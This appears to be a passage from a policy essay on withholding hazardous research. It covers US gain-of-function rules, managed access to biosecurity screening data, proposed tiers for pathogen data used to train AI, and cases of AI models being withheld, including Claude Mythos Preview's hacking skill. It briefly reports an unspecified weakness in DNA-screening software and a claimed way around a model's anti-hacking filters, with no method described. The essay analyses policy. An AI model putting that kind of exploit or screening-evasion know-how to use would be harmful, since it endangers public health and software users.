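| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Ordered a replacement and a suspension of dangerous gain-of-function work |
| July 2026 | Policy on high-risk life sciences research | Barred federal funding for the most dangerous category |

### From the 2014 pause to the 2024 policy

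The 2014 pause followed several accidents at the government's own laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax that they thought was dead and had contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. The forgotten smallpox vials turned up in Maryland the same summer. None of these incidents involved an engineered pandemic virus, but they undermined the assurance that the best laboratories could be trusted with one.

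The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, wanted to curtail work that could create pandemic pathogens until someone had measured its risks and benefits and compared it with safer methods. An opposing group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that the results were too unpredictable for an accurate comparison of risks and benefits. Unpredictability is a poor defense of an experiment that could start a pandemic, because if nobody can estimate the benefit, it is hard to say that it justifies the risk. The argument is fair for basic research in general, where the main thing at stake is money.

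Epstein thinks the most important condition in the early rules was what he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. The 2013 version allowed scientists to create an enhanced virus only if natural evolution could produce it. The 2017 version required the virus to be a "credible source" of a future pandemic, which left room for viruses that people might make. If a virus would never arise outside the laboratory, the laboratory is the only likely source of an outbreak, and learning how to fight it has little value. The 2024 policy dropped this principle but still required the benefits to justify the risks. Epstein worries that researchers could meet that test by citing knowledge that might someday prove useful.

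The 2017 framework also led to only four reviews by the health department in seven years. The department approved two projects with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of another and rejected the last. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create these enhanced pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institutions or misunderstood the definition. Unless that explains the gap, most of the relevant research was not being reviewed.

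That definition was central to the argument over NIH money for coronavirus research in Wuhan. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research there, and Anthony Fauci denied it. Epstein explains that Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that met the threshold for special review. NIH says the viruses in that project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have become it, and no definitive evidence shows whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or a market.

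### Fourteen months of suspension

The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which directed officials to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and to write a replacement policy within 120 days.

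The deadline passed in early September 2025 with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that he was very disappointed. Critics of gain-of-function research feared that risky work was continuing, and scientists whose projects NIH had suspended still had no final rule to follow. The White House approved the replacement policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late, and released it on July 28.

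The suspension continued after the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said flagged projects would stay paused until agencies had issued detailed guidance and the new independent review body existed. It allowed until mid-October for the review body and mid-November for the guidance. A Chinese feature article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. That share is surprising for a list meant to prevent sudden catastrophe, because tuberculosis kills many people but spreads slowly and can be treated.

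### What the 2026 policy bans

The United States Government policy replaces a list of named pathogens with a test of what an experiment might do. Research is "dangerous" if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment. Research is only "potentially" dangerous, and can go to the review body, if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of such an outcome.

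The policy gives no number for either phrase. A team that thinks its experiment has a 5 percent chance of making a bacterium resistant to a drug can't tell from the text whether to apply for review or abandon the idea. A footnote says officials should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, although the policy's opening says some research should never happen. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive".

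The American Society for Microbiology objected the day after the release. ASM (2026) supports firm oversight but argues that the definitions are broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work is unclear, and the penalties are severe. After a violation, a laboratory can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The society expects the ban to weaken the country's defenses against disease. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

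The society represents people whose grants are at stake, but its complaint about clarity is sound. When rules are vague and penalties are severe, cautious scientists will avoid useful work close to the limits of what is allowed, while a careless or dishonest one can still declare that a project is safe. The policy lets the review body audit up to a quarter of these declarations each year. Better facilities would reduce accidents, but they wouldn't prevent someone else from copying a published method, so they don't answer the whole case for a ban.

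Private research remains the largest gap in US oversight. Institutions that take federal money must report their privately funded dangerous work, but the policy only encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight. Researchers can also look for money abroad. After the ferret dispute, Fouchier continued his studies with European Union funding.

### Existing viruses, computer designs and publication

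The policy does not require anyone to destroy existing viruses. Its ban on remaking extinct agents does not mention keeping one that a laboratory has already rebuilt, such as the 1918 influenza virus. Other federal rules on holding dangerous pathogens still apply. For borderline projects that pass review, the required safety plan can limit who may enter the laboratory or handle the material.

The policy requires researchers who discover midway that they may have done prohibited work to stop immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. The mousepox case showed the need for this kind of stopping rule. But the policy does not specify who then decides whether to keep or destroy the new virus, or guarantee that a team that reports promptly will keep its grant. A frightened researcher might throw out the virus and report nothing, as some reportedly did after the mousepox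 paper. The policy would be safer if it protected researchers who report honestly and required an inventory before anyone destroyed anything.

The policy exempts computer work, including the design of a new agent, unless the project involves a country or organization the government has listed as a concern. The rules for dangerous research apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. This closes part of a gap that Epstein identified in the 2024 policy, which might not have covered a pathogen designed from scratch with AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group of agencies to follow developments where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group a duty to monitor but no power to stop a project or withhold a file.

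The 2026 policy has few requirements for publication. If a journal asks authors to identify covered research, the authors must describe their precautions and any limits their funding places on sharing information. Journals "should consider" their own review procedures. A safety plan can require researchers to alert a publisher before they submit a manuscript, but the policy sets up no general government review of finished papers, and according to the United States Government summary, it is not meant to impede publication. In 2012 NSABB urged the government to quickly develop a secure way to share details that were too dangerous to print. The policy does not create one, so journals would still need one if they withheld details from another pair of ferret papers.

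## Who should get the withheld details, and who decides?

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and partners on AI-designed proteins and the software that screens DNA orders. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the data that the authors left out and decides who may have them. This arrangement is a working example of the sharing system that NSABB wanted in 2012.

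The authors had found a weakness in the screening software, and its makers had repaired it well before publication. Bruce Wittmann, one of the authors, says in a Microsoft Research podcast that the first repair took a week or two and the first draft a month, but that the team then spent at least a year and a half deciding what the paper should contain. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that some of the experts it consulted wanted everything published so others could reproduce and build on the work, while others urged restraint. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague to reproduce. Adding the missing details to the paper would have given them to everyone, so the authors offered them to approved applicants instead.

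### How an applicant gets the data

To decide what needed protection, the authors asked whether publishing each item would make harm any easier than public tools already did. They could therefore include much more in the final paper than in their December 2024 preprint. They sorted the rest into three tiers. The lowest holds the redesigned protein sequences, the next adds the screening result for each sequence, and the highest holds the complete software.

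An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says in the podcast that the checks are meant to rule some people out, but that a scientist with a recognizable institution and a reason for asking shouldn't find them hard to pass. Someone without an institution can explain why. Successful applicants sign an agreement tailored to their request, including a promise of confidentiality, and then receive the data. IBBIS sends rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute.

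Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program permanently, and another trusted organization can take over if IBBIS has to stop. The *Legionella* collection in Pittsburgh had no such protection when the hospital closed its laboratory.

The appeal is the weakest part of the arrangement, because applicants can appeal only to the organization that refused them. Alexanian also co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft, whose researchers led the work, paid for the endowment. A scientist who suspects that the paper is wrong therefore has to get the evidence from people with a stake in the paper. IBBIS may well treat such requests fairly, but having an outsider review refusals would cost little and remove the doubt.

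The restrictions also have no fixed end date. Microsoft says that IBBIS can declassify the data when the risks subside, but it gives no test for deciding when that has happened.

### What has happened since

IBBIS does not seem to have published figures on applications, refusals or waiting times, so outsiders can't tell whether access is as easy as Alexanian hoped. The clearest sign that the system is still in use is that in July 2026 Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues withheld the supplementary data for a second paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), and told readers to request them through IBBIS. Many of the same people wrote both papers, so this is not yet evidence that other scientists have adopted the idea.

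The second paper also bears on when the restrictions should end. It found that the repaired screening software worked well against the AI design tools now in wide use, which weakens the case for keeping the oldest data closed. But Wittmann and colleagues expect such screening to become less effective as design tools improve. A review is worth scheduling because it could reasonably support either keeping or lifting the restrictions.

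Other groups are working on the stage before publication, when only the people who can repair a weakness should know about it. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi), a consortium founded in 2024 describes agreements for sharing such findings privately and plans for a permanent working group. The consortium has already had to coordinate responses to at least two studies.

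### Grading data before anyone trains AI on them

IBBIS receives data that someone has already produced and judged to be dangerous. Two papers from 2026 propose making that judgment earlier. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) makes the case in *Science*, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) details a system with five Biosecurity Data Levels.

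The proposal is based on the idea that a biological AI model's abilities depend closely on its training data. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model then performed poorly on human viruses. The proposed levels restrict data according to what a model could learn from them.

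| Level | What AI could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Traits such as which species a virus can infect, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Approval of the particular use |
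| 4 | What makes altered viruses more dangerous than natural ones, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a secure computing environment. They would send their programs to the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers in England and the United States already study patient records this way, although they don't train large AI models.

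Under Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would grade their own data before collecting them, and a local or regional committee would check the grade by a guaranteed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying experiments. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues insist on deadlines and appeals because NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, some scientists have found their decisions arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The new rules would also cover privately funded laboratories, most of which the 2026 federal policy on dangerous research does not cover.

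More than 100 researchers signed an appeal for safeguards after a conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, but they did not endorse these five levels. Yassif, a signatory who writes for the security nonprofit NTI, says the appeal calls for a wide range of technical and policy measures. She also says it is still an open question how broad data controls need to be.

The levels would apply only to new data. Yassif thinks that trying to withdraw public data would probably fail and could harm public health, and that most of the data needed to train future models do not exist yet. Restricting only new data makes the plan more practical, but developers could still train on everything already in public archives. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need measurements of what viruses do, as well as genetic sequences, to gain the most dangerous abilities, but they acknowledge that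 some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone. If larger models can do the same for the most dangerous traits, the plan will burden virologists without stopping many people who want to misuse AI.

### Cost, outbreaks, fairness and reproducibility

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 National Academies report, warned that restricting "large swaths" of training data was impractical and more likely to hinder research. Bloomfield and colleagues propose narrower restrictions that would leave most biological data at level 0. But level 1 could include nearly every new genome of an animal or plant virus, so many virologists would face restrictions in their ordinary work. Small laboratories also could not afford their own secure environments with enough computing power to train AI, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, possibly with user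 fees to keep it running.

The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a serious outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an otherwise favorable blog post, raises doubts about whether this would happen fast enough. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, and companies were designing vaccines before WHO declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak would be. It would be safer to lift them automatically when health authorities report a new virus spreading among people, and to require the panel to act to restore them.

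Whether access is fair depends on how reviewers judge trustworthiness. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) warn that reviewers who rely on government connections and prestige will favor already privileged institutions and may exclude scientists in the regions most likely to suffer an outbreak. They are discussing early access to AI models, but the warning also applies to data. In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions vouch for their own staff who want to use biological AI tools. That could be quick for scientists at a famous university, but it would help equally capable scientists less if reviewers didn't know their institution.

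A country that supplied virus samples and was then refused the resulting data would have a serious grievance and might stop sending samples. Secure environments could help because a poor laboratory could work with the data remotely without building a guarded data center, though someone would still have to pay the laboratory's fees.

The levels would also make some results harder to reproduce. A model trained on the most hazardous data could not leave the secure environment, so other scientists would need approval to test it there. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting fake records that would reveal a thief who used them, but warn that honest researchers might use the fakes by accident. That seems a serious drawback, since one undetected fake could spoil a study. Full records of who ran which program on which data would be a better safeguard and also help other scientists check the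 work.

### The unilateralist's curse

Every person who receives a copy of withheld data could release it. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a general form of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the group, and that person may well have made the biggest mistake in judging the action.

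Each added holder raises the total risk of a wrongful release in the same way that each added year raises the total risk of a leak. If ten holders each independently have a 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing something, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. To bring the total down to 5 percent, each holder's chance would have to be about 0.5 percent.

The holders could instead agree to vote. Suppose that each of the ten would favor a harmful release 5 percent of the time and a beneficial one 70 percent of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate the effects of different voting rules.

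| Rule | Chance of a harmful release | Chance of a beneficial release |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder can release | 40% | More than 99.9% |
| At least six must agree | About 0.0003% | 85% |
| All ten must agree | Practically zero | 3% |

Requiring six votes prevents nearly all harmful releases and still allows most beneficial ones, while requiring unanimity prevents almost all releases of either kind. A vote helps only if those who are outvoted respect it and it happens before anyone discloses the details. NSABB voted on the ferret experiments after Fouchier had presented them in a conference talk.

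The calculation assumes that the holders make their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same faulty report, they will tend to be wrong together. The chance of a harmful release could then be as low as 5 percent even if any holder can release the details alone, but voting would offer little protection. The holders should therefore share their evidence before they vote, and the group should include people who drew on different sources.

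Managed access can bring back the unilateralist's curse, because each approved scientist becomes another person who could leak the data. If 100 scientists each independently have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking a dataset, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent. A careful committee can lower the risk for each person, but it can't reduce the number of people much without turning away legitimate scientists. This is the best argument for secure environments, where scientists can use the data without having a copy.

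### Does the curse apply to destroying a last copy?

If ten laboratories each have a sample, the material is lost only if all ten wrongly destroy theirs. If each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance of losing the material is about one in ten trillion. Extra holders therefore make this kind of mistake less likely.

Suppose, however, that there is only one copy and any of ten officials can have it destroyed. If each has a 5 percent chance of using that power wrongly, the chance of losing the material is again 40 percent. In Pittsburgh, the hospital's management could order the destruction of the *Legionella* collection without the consent of the two scientists who had built it. If destruction required two independent officials to agree, the chance that both would wrongly approve it would be only 0.25 percent. The rule would also block some justified destruction. If each official would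 correctly approve it 70 percent of the time, both would do so only 49 percent of the time.

The smallpox stocks already have something like this protection, because neither the United States nor Russia can destroy the other's samples. If the two governments decided independently, both would have to be wrong for the world to lose the virus by mistake. But the World Health Assembly wants them to act together, and if both obeyed a mistaken decision by the Assembly, the second stock would provide no protection. Until both agree to obey, either government can also prevent complete destruction, even if destruction is justified.

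### A written case for withholding

A committee also needs to know what to consider before it restricts something. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a template with five parts. It is meant for AI safety research, but nothing in it is specific to AI. Before withholding anything, a committee would have to write down:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
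2. how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do;
3. whether removing details, combining data or controlling access would reduce the danger;
4. how much to release, from full publication, through a redacted version or copies for vetted people, to a delayed release;
5. a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction, so whoever wants secrecy has to justify it. The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. They sign an entry in a public log that gives the kind of material withheld, the level of restriction and the date for reconsidering it. People can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of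 its members must not have taken part in the first decision.

The template would have helped with the supposed new botulinum toxin of 2013, because the fifth part could have made tests of existing antitoxins the condition for publishing the sequence. But none of the five parts covers what other people lose while the material stays secret, so a committee could complete the template conscientiously and still prolong a false alarm. The template needs a sixth part that names the people who need the material and explains how they will get it.

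### When secrecy protects the institution

An institution can also use a real hazard as an excuse to hide poor work or protect a commercial advantage. Navaie warns of "selective opacity", and Trump and colleagues say holding back an AI model can become "a moat, a liability shield". A public log with names in it makes this harder, because critics at least know that something is missing and whom to ask. WHO's redacted inspection reports on the smallpox repositories show that outsiders can learn about a laboratory's failings without learning how to exploit them.

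Navaie's system is weaker for companies. It uses the same levels of restriction for dangerous information and trade secrets, so a company could label an embarrassing test result as dangerous. The log should state which reason applies, and someone the company does not pay should have to agree with any claim of danger. For some research, Navaie lets a company's own safety team replace the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but still requires a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure, which are the claims a company would have most reason to protect.

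A log entry can itself create an attention hazard. If the researchers behind the *Science* paper had announced in 2023 that they were withholding a weakness in DNA screening, they would have told the wrong people where to look before anyone had repaired it. In such cases the committee could give a sealed entry to an outside body, which would publish it after the repair or on a fixed date.

Someone also has to read the log and challenge bad decisions. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person assessed it, but the result suggests that researchers often don't check each other's work even when they are allowed to. Funders who want withheld results checked may have to pay someone to do it.

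The date for reconsidering a restriction is the most useful part of the template, but Navaie attaches no automatic consequence to missing it, so the restriction continues until someone complains. The missed deadlines for destroying the smallpox stocks show that a date alone is not much of a safeguard. Automatic publication would be too dangerous, because nobody could undo it if the material still posed a threat. It would be better to transfer the decision automatically to a new committee with no members from the old one. This would give the original holder a reason to meet the deadline without automatically releasing the material.

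## What happened when AI developers held models back?

OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 from the public for nine months in 2019. Meta lost control of LLaMA about a week after announcing it in 2023. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released a model of the same class to the public 63 days later. These periods are very short compared with the decades the smallpox stocks have spent under guard.

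### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its output was unusually fluent for 2019. OpenAI announced it that February and warned that people could use it to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The company published a paper and the smallest version, then released the larger versions in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Size (number of weights) |
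|---|---|---|
| February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| August | Large | 774 million |
| November | Full | 1.5 billion |

Two recent computer science graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size model before OpenAI released its version. They did so on August 22, two days after the third step, having trained the model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It performed about as well as OpenAI's on most tests. They argued that withholding the original made little sense when people with a modest budget could repeat the work.

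OpenAI held its own version back for another 75 days. This last part of the delay protected very little, because anyone willing to use the copy didn't have to wait. It was also an accidental experiment, since a model much like OpenAI's had been free to download since August, and nobody reported a wave of fake news from it.

In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Researchers at Cornell University had found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. The Cornell result was a good reason to expect that releasing the full model would add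 little danger beyond the August release, and OpenAI could not have had that result in February.

Many researchers had objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. The charge that OpenAI overstated the danger looks right for GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and wanted the field to practice before stronger models arrived. The false alarm also gave people a reason to discount later warnings.

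### LLaMA's week of managed access

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and companies could apply for access, and Meta sent the complete weights to those it approved. Any recipient could then leak them, and by March 3 somebody had posted the files online for anyone to download.

Meta tried to get some of the copies taken down but kept approving applicants, and said its approach still balanced responsibility and openness. Within weeks, hobbyists had the smallest model running on ordinary laptops, and a Stanford team had turned it into a chatbot for less than $600. In July Meta stopped vetting applicants and released the successor, Llama 2, as an open-weight model.

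No major harm from the leak has come to light. LLaMA was not dangerous enough for the loss of control to matter much, but if it had been, Meta could have done nothing about the leak.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic kept control of Claude Mythos Preview by letting outsiders use it only through hosted services. It announced the model on April 7, 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says AI models can now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating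 system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders access to its model before others. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to less careful developers, and wanted important software fixed first.

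The restriction failed in a small way on the first day. Bloomberg later reported that an unauthorized group had gained access on April 7 through a contractor's environment. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group was reportedly curious about new models and had no plans to attack anyone. As far as is known, its members could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could shut them out. The company was alerted by an outside tip, which is not very reassuring, because intruders who talk are the easiest to catch and a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet.

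### How far ahead was the model?

The research group Epoch AI published the fullest outside check on Anthropic's claims, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, on June 11, 2026. It reviews the public evidence and treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. An attacker needs both, and a model may have improved much more at one than the other.

The evidence for a jump in exploitation was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Claims that the two models were equal relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one partners received, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

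It was much less clear that the model was better at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE said even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

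This division matters for the decision to withhold the model. The main reason to keep it from attackers was its skill at exploitation, and Anthropic was right about that. Anthropic had a weaker case that defenders needed this particular model, which rested mainly on its skill at finding flaws. The two skills overlap, though, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

### What 63 days bought

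On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, so their head start was longer than 63 days.

Nobody has published a total for the flaws that partners had fixed by June 9. The nearest figures are in a May 22 update, also titled Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Other partners reported faster patching but gave no comparable count.

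The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the totals from May 22. Anthropic (2026) gives the same totals for November 2, covering all its models and every severity of flaw.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
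| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

If patches arrived at a steady rate between those dates, maintainers had fixed about 155 of the flaws by June 9. They had patched a somewhat larger share of the serious ones, 75 of 530, by May 22. Both counts are probably too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Nearly two-thirds of the reports sent by November went to maintainers without an outside check, so some of the apparent backlog may be false alarms.

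Even so, the window was too short for the work. The software industry usually gives a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details. A maintainer who received a report on April 7 still had 27 days left when Fable 5 came out, and most received theirs later. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and many maintainers were volunteers already swamped by poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Once a patch is released, users still have to install it, and many had not done so when WannaCry struck.

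These projects did not need a better model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general release. Anthropic says the difference is mainly that companies were repairing their own code, while fixes to open-source software usually had to go through volunteers. Donations came to only $4 million, compared with $100 million in credits, and more money for maintainers might have improved safety more than the same amount of free searching.

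### Fable's safeguards and the June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block help with hacking, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around them. If the filters worked, defenders kept much of their advantage after June 9.

Anthropic had been doubtful about such filters a week earlier. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, says that general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Perhaps those safeguards were nearly finished. If not, the company had decided to accept weaker ones than it had just called necessary. Its later account of Fable says that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a method that broadly defeated the safeguards, but that somebody probably would eventually.

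On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials appeared to believe that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It said that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

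Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the order on June 30 and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. By then, the public had been able to use the model for only about three of the 85 days since April 7. Any help the extra time gave maintainers was unplanned. The order also interrupted legitimate work around the world, and Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. But both models went offline soon after the order arrived, and no government could have taken LLaMA offline that way.

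### When rivals caught up

A defender-first window is most useful while nobody else can offer the same ability. The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from its predecessors, with significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. By May 22, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. It completed one of them in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed that one.

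If rivals had merely kept to Epoch AI's trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation around early November 2026, though the error range runs from July 2026 to May 2027. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

OpenAI almost certainly passed Mythos Preview's April level within eight months, at the early end of that range, and possibly much sooner. On December 1 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports that these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test was easier than AISI intended, because a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and the network had no active defenders. But it was much better protected than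 the network Mythos Preview first beat in April.

AISI ran those tests with safeguards off, so they measure what a model can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from it. They still suggest that Anthropic released Fable 5 months before a rival would have made the restriction pointless. Waiting another month would at least have taken the first reports past the 90-day mark. But it would also have kept a very capable model from defenders outside the program and from millions of people who had no interest in hacking. It is a separate question how much such a wait delays an attacker who can get the same ability in other ways.

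### Was it publicity?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move". Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, pointed out that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched, and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for the rest. Epoch AI's review three days later partly supported him on finding flaws, but it also found the large gain in exploitation, so the danger was more than marketing.

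Soon after the announcement, the AI critic Gary Marcus, who doesn't dispute that AI can do harm, quoted a skeptic in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* The skeptic thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" by boasting of a model that others could not evaluate. AISI and several partners did evaluate the model, and some published what they found, but ordinary researchers couldn't choose their own tests. Wiblin, who had helped to raise the alarm, responded to the charge that he had been too alarmist in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at about even.

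Anthropic has good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. For each flaw, it lists a hash, which is a digital fingerprint of the details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash, so the company can't quietly rewrite a finding. The hash can't show in advance that a finding is correct or serious. The listed dates are also weak evidence on their own, because Anthropic supplies them from its own records and they can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared.

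The list was also out of date for most of the summer. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, found in June that the list showed 27 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 88 published advisories. Garrity (2026), who follows the project for VulnCheck, says Anthropic did not update the list between May 22 and late summer. So outsiders could not check the results while Anthropic was moving from restricted access to general release. By November the list had 7,349 entries, most of them still sealed.

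### Who got to be a defender?

A private company decided who would receive one of the most powerful hacking tools in the world, and it mostly chose other large companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, describes access as limited to "a few major technology companies". The first group was larger than that, with about 50 members, but the best-known were largely big technology firms. Several of them compete with smaller businesses that had to wait. This case fits Trump and colleagues' warning that early access to AI favors already privileged institutions.

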